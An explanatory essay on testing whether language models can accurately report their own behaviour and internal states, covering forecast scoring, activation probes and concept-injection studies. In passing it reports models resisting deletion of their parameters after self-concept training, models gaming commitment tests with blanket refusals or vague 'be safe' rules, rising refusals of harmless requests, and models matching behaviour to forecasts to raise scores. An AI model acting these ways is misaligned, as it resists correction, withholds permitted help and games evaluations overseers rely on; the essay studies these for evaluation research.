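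This removes the reward for predictable behaviour, but training the reports may still change the behaviour, because the same weights produce both. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what they are, with no mention of preferences or actions. Models trained to identify with their parameters rejected proposals to delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Across all the self-descriptions tested, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the predicted direction. A developer who trains a model's self-reports should therefore also constrain its behaviour, as *Self-CTRL* did with the coins, and measure that behaviour afterwards.

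Another remedy is to compare models on samples with equal entropy, as Binder and colleagues did when they tested whether forecasts followed a change in behaviour. This stops a model from gaining credit for less varied behaviour, but it doesn't block the other two routes. It also misses behaviour that becomes more typical without becoming less varied, though an outside predictor can detect that change. If a model gives nearly the same answer to everything, there may be no varied sample to match.

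### Scoring against the best forecast

The evaluator can also remove t(1 − t) from the score. This term is the penalty that the best possible forecast of the behaviour would receive, so subtracting it leaves only (q − t)², the error of the forecast itself. The evaluator doesn't know t, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the error without bias from two or more runs. If the model says "yes" in a share s of n runs, the estimate is

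(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time, forecasts 70%, and the evaluator runs it twice. The estimate is 0.09 after two "yes" answers, −0.21 after one of each and 0.49 after two "no" answers. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the estimate averages zero. A model that always says "yes" and forecasts 100% also scores zero, so always giving the same answer no longer scores better on average than varying the answers and forecasting the mix accurately.

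A model can still improve this score by changing its behaviour to match its forecasts. If it forecasts that it will say "yes" 70% of the time but does so 90% of the time, it can reduce its error to zero by changing either the forecast or the behaviour. The score may also still favour rigid behaviour in practice, because a model that can estimate its rates only roughly will find it easier to forecast an answer it always gives. The evaluator therefore needs to test forecasts against a frozen copy of the model, or at least keep forecasts and answers in separate contexts and avoid training the behaviour on the score.

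*Self-CTRL* applies a similar correction to explanations, measuring how much an explanation improves an outsider's predictions as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Training only the explanations raised this figure from −0.09 to 0.81. Training only the behaviour lowered it to −0.29, meaning the outsider predicted the model's responses less accurately with the explanation than without it. When behaviour is easier to predict, the outsider's predictions are also better without an explanation, so an explanation has less room to improve them.

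### When conformity is the aim

Sometimes a developer wants the model to do what it said. If a model states that it will not help with a cyberattack, its later refusal is welcome even if the statement caused it. When *Self-CTRL* trained behaviour to follow stated rules, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

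A test of such commitments measures control, the model's ability to make its behaviour match a statement. Someone who says "I'll leave at nine" and sets an alarm may reliably leave at nine without knowing when they would have left otherwise. To separate control from introspection, an evaluator can compare the model's behaviour with and without its forecast in the context, and can also give it a random forecast presented as its own. If the model follows the random forecast, it can keep to a statement, but its accuracy when a forecast is in the context isn't evidence that it knew what it would have done without one.

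A model can also pass a test of commitment trivially, by promising to refuse every request and doing so, or by promising something too vague to break. During development of *Self-CTRL*, models often ended up giving "be safe" as their principle for every situation. The researchers responded by asking for specific conditions for refusal and penalising refusals that the stated rule didn't require. Even so, the method taught Qwen3-8B little about when it would refuse, because that model complied with nearly every training request and a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one. A test of commitment therefore needs both requests that the model has said it will refuse and requests that it has said it will answer.

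## Do reports about internal states depend on those states?

To check a report about an internal state, an evaluator has to measure the state or create it. Both are possible because a language model's internal states are its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes on to later ones. A linear probe multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights by training on labelled examples. If a probe separates happy sentences from sad ones, the activations contain information about sentiment.

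### Labels computed from activations

In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can report what such a probe would find. They trained a probe on a model's activations to separate descriptions of acceptable actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", from descriptions of unacceptable ones. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the probe's output, then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. In another version, they based the labels on a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a great deal, instead of a moral category. The model did well in both versions, and they concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

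But a sentence's activations depend on the sentence, so a model could learn that label 1 goes with kind actions. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still picked out a definite direction in the activations, but its output no longer matched a visible property of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, they compared the model with the classifier mentioned earlier, which sees only the numerical codes for the input words. Given the same number of examples, the classifier did at least as well as the model.

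They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gives a model a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The model must report how strongly its activations favour the true answer or the false one. A classifier that saw only the input codes for "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the accuracy of both models tested. For one of the two reports, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. This shows that the input contained enough information to do the task. It doesn't show that the models were worse at it, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30.

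Given these controls, success on the original tests is no longer evidence of privileged access, since an outsider who reads the same sentences can succeed too. But the controls don't prove that the models ignored their activations. A model might fail on shuffled labels because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from a few examples.

### Controlling activations

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations. When they told a model to imitate the sentences labelled 1, the probe's output rose. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model can raise the probe's output by writing an obviously kind sentence. In another version, Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's output with a fixed sentence, but the model might still have been planning to write a kind one.

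Aoki and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. They told a model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and gave it a score from 0 to 100 after each turn, without explaining how they calculated it. Some sessions rewarded a high output from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, others rewarded a low output, and the rest gave random scores. They also asked the model how it judged the sentence. If a model can control its activations, the probe output and the model's stated judgment should both end higher when the score rewards a high output than when it rewards a low one.

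The difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but always small. More than half of the significant results involved sentiment. Qwen3-8B had 19 significant results in 30 comparisons, while the larger Qwen3-32B had only six.

Some of these results may not reflect control. In the sentiment sessions, the probe's output rose over time even when the scores were random. Scores would therefore rise for a model rewarded for positive sentiment and fall for one rewarded for negative sentiment. A run of high scores might also make the conversation more positive.

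### Causal bypassing

Researchers can also create an internal state and see whether the model's report changes. They hope the intervention changes the report by changing the state. But the intervention may instead change both directly, without the state affecting the report. This problem is called causal bypassing, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with describing it.

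For example, a patient who takes a drug that speeds up the heart may report a racing heart because they feel it or because they read the leaflet. The report is accurate either way, but in the second case the patient would have said the same even if the drug had failed.

Causal bypassing is hard to rule out in finetuned models. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data contained no such descriptions. Training might have given the models a preference for risk that they can detect, or it might have taught them separately to take risks and to call themselves risk-takers. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that training instead changes the model's idea of the assistant character it writes as. A model that knows what Spider-Man values can write both his choices and his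 descriptions of himself without examining its own states.

A model might also guess its preferences from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues controlled for this by finetuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices that followed randomly generated weights, then asking for the weights. A model could guess that buyers want a quiet, cheap washing machine, but not that a particular fictional buyer cares twice as much about noise as about price. The models reported the weights accurately without seeing their earlier choices, which rules out both guessing and rereading. It doesn't rule out causal bypassing, because the same training could have taught both the choices and the reports.

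In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked inside a model for the link between its internal states and its reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes. In a version saved early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they never trained the model to report its preferences.

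The researchers suggest that the reports became accurate once training had stored the preferences in earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put information into words could use them. In support of this, Qwen3-14B reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They also estimated how much each trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But all the accurate models were built from the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the contrast may partly reflect other differences between those versions.

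### Planting a thought

Concept injection may avoid causal bypassing. To create a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In his main prompt, he told the model that he would inject a thought on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the reply.

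A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one such reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

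As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at best. It had no false alarms in 100 control trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model can also avoid false alarms by always answering "no". If half the trials contain an injection, a model that does this is right 50% of the time, while one that detects 20% of injections without false alarms is right 60% of the time.

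The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones could make its reply incoherent. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought while the concept visibly affected its reply, as when it added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

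When a model correctly names an injected concept, its answer may bypass its internal state, since a vector for "bread" makes a model talk about bread. A report that a thought was injected is better evidence, because the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of injection. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett considered this the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

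Lindsey also used injection to make a report false. He forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he injected the "bread" vector before the forced word, the model more often claimed the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier activations, even though it was wrong about where the word came from.

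### Does injection simply produce "yes"?

To test whether injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often.

This control can miss a general push towards "yes" if the model is much surer of the answer to the unrelated question than of whether it has an injected thought. Suppose injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 50 on every question. If the model would otherwise say the Earth is flat once in 10,000 times, it now does so about once in 200, and a small test will probably not detect the change. But if it would otherwise report an injected thought 1% of the time, it now does so about a third of the time. Macar and colleagues describe a study of Mistral-22B in which injection pushed the model towards "yes" by similar amounts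 on both kinds of question.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On unrelated questions, injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no". On the question about injected thoughts, it often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, even on trials where the model went on to answer "no". A general push towards "yes" can't explain this.

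They also asked questions closer to the original one. They injected a vector into Qwen and asked it whether someone had injected a thought into another model, whether it could feel that it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are not good evidence of detection. Even at one of the better layers, it said "yes" to the question about hands 29% of the time and to the one about the cow 16% of the time. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, but some of those reports probably come from a tendency to agree with strange questions.

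Macar and colleagues tested a more specific version of the objection, which is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If only one such direction existed, adding concept A's vector and subtracting concept B's might make the model report a thought, but the reverse could not. They tried 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detected relatively often. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported a thought with either subtraction. A single direction therefore can't fully explain detection, though it might contribute to it.

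Another possibility is that injection makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought gives it an opportunity. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about "a concept of your choice". Claude Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told models that mentioning any concept would be penalised. The models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms, so a tendency to mention the concept is unlikely to be the main explanation.

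### Injected or merely unusual?

In Lindsey's trials, the model's internal state was unusual exactly when he had injected something. A model could therefore succeed by detecting anything unusual, without being able to tell that someone had altered its activations.

Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities by adding trials that changed only the prompt. They told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say somehow related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could usually tell injection trials from ordinary ones, but they often classified the prompt-only trials as injections too. When the models were also given the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, Llama did about as well as chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

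The reports therefore don't show that these models can recognise injection in particular, but they may still show that the models detect something about their internal state. An instruction to be obsessed with a concept probably changes the model's state, so a model that has to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing unusual" could reasonably choose the first. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. On injection trials, the text is normal, so the model can't have noticed anything unusual in it.

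In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection if the report depends on that state through an internal route. They don't consider anomaly detection an alternative explanation.

Models do not report a thought after every anomaly. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's usual reply to the explanation of the experiment, "Ok.", with "Bread." Without an injection, neither model reported a thought. This result is compatible with that of Singh and colleagues, because Lederman and Mahowald tested larger models and one strange word is a much weaker disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed.

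### Detection without identification

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models often detected an injected concept without being able to name it. Among coherent replies, Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at the best layer, but it never named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whichever concept the researchers had injected.

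If the models had partial access to the content of the thought, their wrong guesses should have been related to that content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened and then guess what it was. Continuing to inject the vector pushes some guesses towards the right answer. When the injection stopped before the model began its reply, the model named the concept far less often.

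The trials in which Qwen appeared to say the injected word beforehand support this explanation. Seeing the word helped the model identify the injected thought more than it helped the model detect one. At one layer, the rate of correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest increase in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

A single success rate that combines detection and identification hides this difference. The difference also means that evaluators shouldn't trust the details in a model's report just because the model correctly detected an injection. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 described a thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey could not verify the description and suggested that it might be an embellishment.

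### From disturbance to report

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads to a report in Gemma3-27B. They used a tool that breaks down a layer's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of content. They found this sequence:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to certain kinds of disturbance and provides a little evidence that something has changed.
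2. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers. When nothing is injected, the gate features push the model towards answering "no".
3. If the gate features become weak enough, the model no longer defaults to "no" and can report a thought.

Resetting the gate features to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to the values that an injection produces, without injecting anything, made the model report a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the features that most directly promote "yes" made little difference, which is further evidence against the explanation that injection simply makes the model more likely to say "yes".

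The default "no" appears late in training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B first became able to tell the two cases apart when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a bias against answering "yes". When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training can also create a narrower ability. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained a model that detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, but one of their models missed vectors that pointed in directions unlike those it was trained on.

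### Which sentence did the researchers alter?

Evaluators can avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues showed models several numbered sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had received the injection. If the injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, that doesn't help it here. Always naming the same sentence does no better than chance if the evaluator chooses the sentence for the injection at random.

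Zou and colleagues used ten words instead of sentences and let the model answer "none". They looked only at the first word of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

| Model | Correct location when a word was altered | Correct "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
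| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |

All three models located the altered word far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten positions. However, Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. The word labels also affected the results. When they labelled the words with digits in random order, LLaMA named a word as altered on 87% of trials in which they had altered none.

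Zou and colleagues found that different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, controlled different parts of the answer. One group affected whether the model named a word or answered "none", and one or two other heads helped determine which word it named. When the researchers combined the first group's activity from an injection at one word with the other heads' activity from an injection at a different word, the model usually named the word indicated by the other heads. The reports therefore depended on internal activity that the researchers could identify and change.

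Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how difficult this task is. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences, using a vector four times as large as the model's typical activations. They then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe, which read the activations just before the model answered.

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
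|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, so early in training the model's answers were no better than guesses, even though the probe could read the location from its activations almost perfectly. Even before training, when the weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In a separate experiment with untrained networks and an even stronger injection, a probe could still locate the altered sentence better than chance after another 256 tokens of text that contained no question about it.

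A large disturbance thus leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself. The model still has to learn to report it, and by the end of pretraining OLMo usually could. But such a report only requires the model to read an obvious signal, which is much different from explaining how it reached a conclusion. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector six layers later, so results from one setting are weak evidence of its general ability.

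These results may be compatible with the finding by Macar and colleagues that models learn to detect injections only after pretraining. Naming a sentence only requires finding the most disturbed one, whereas answering "yes" or "no" requires a threshold for how large a disturbance counts as an injected thought. The later training may teach models that threshold.

A model can also have a state that affects its behaviour without reporting it, so a denial is weak evidence that the state is absent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable at the point where it formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. Without it, the model almost never reported the state more often than in matched control trials, even when asked while the state was present, and the largest excess was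 2.2 percentage points.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that most injection studies also lack an independent observer. Some compare the model with a classifier that reads only the model's input, and others ask the injected model about another model. Neither comparison shows how much an outsider could infer from the visible reply. Rubin and colleagues' probe is independent but reads the activations directly, and it located the injections more accurately than the model did.

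### Can behaviour show that a model represents its own states?

Some philosophers and psychologists reserve "introspection" for second-order processes, in which a system represents its own states as states. A first-order process responds to a state without representing it. For example, a model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but this does not show that the model knows it has such a representation.

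Lindsey defines introspection as requiring a second-order representation, but says his experiments provide only indirect evidence of one. He argues that an urge to say "bread" could directly make a model say "bread", but could not directly make it say "yes, I detect an injected thought". To give that answer, the model must first register something about its own state, even if only that the state is unusual.

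Singh and colleagues reply that a very simple program could do the same by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the state, but few people would say that the program represents its own states. A more sophisticated system could give the same reports, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues therefore want experiments in which first-order and second-order explanations predict different results, as well as evidence from inside the model that a separate process monitors its states.

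Looking inside models hasn't settled the dispute. The gate features in Gemma respond to many different disturbances and control whether the model reports a thought. One could call these features a simple representation that something is wrong, or a more complicated version of the program that checks the size of its activations. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that there may be no clear theoretical line between responding to a representation and representing it.

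Whether a shared source for choices and reports is evidence of introspection depends on how introspection is defined. In their experiment, Atkinson and colleagues treat it as evidence that the reports are grounded in the process they describe, while the essay uses it to explain how a model could describe itself accurately without introspection. Both could be right about the same model. If its choices and reports draw on the same stored preferences, changing those preferences should change both. The reports would then be useful to a developer, even if the model never represents the preferences as its own.
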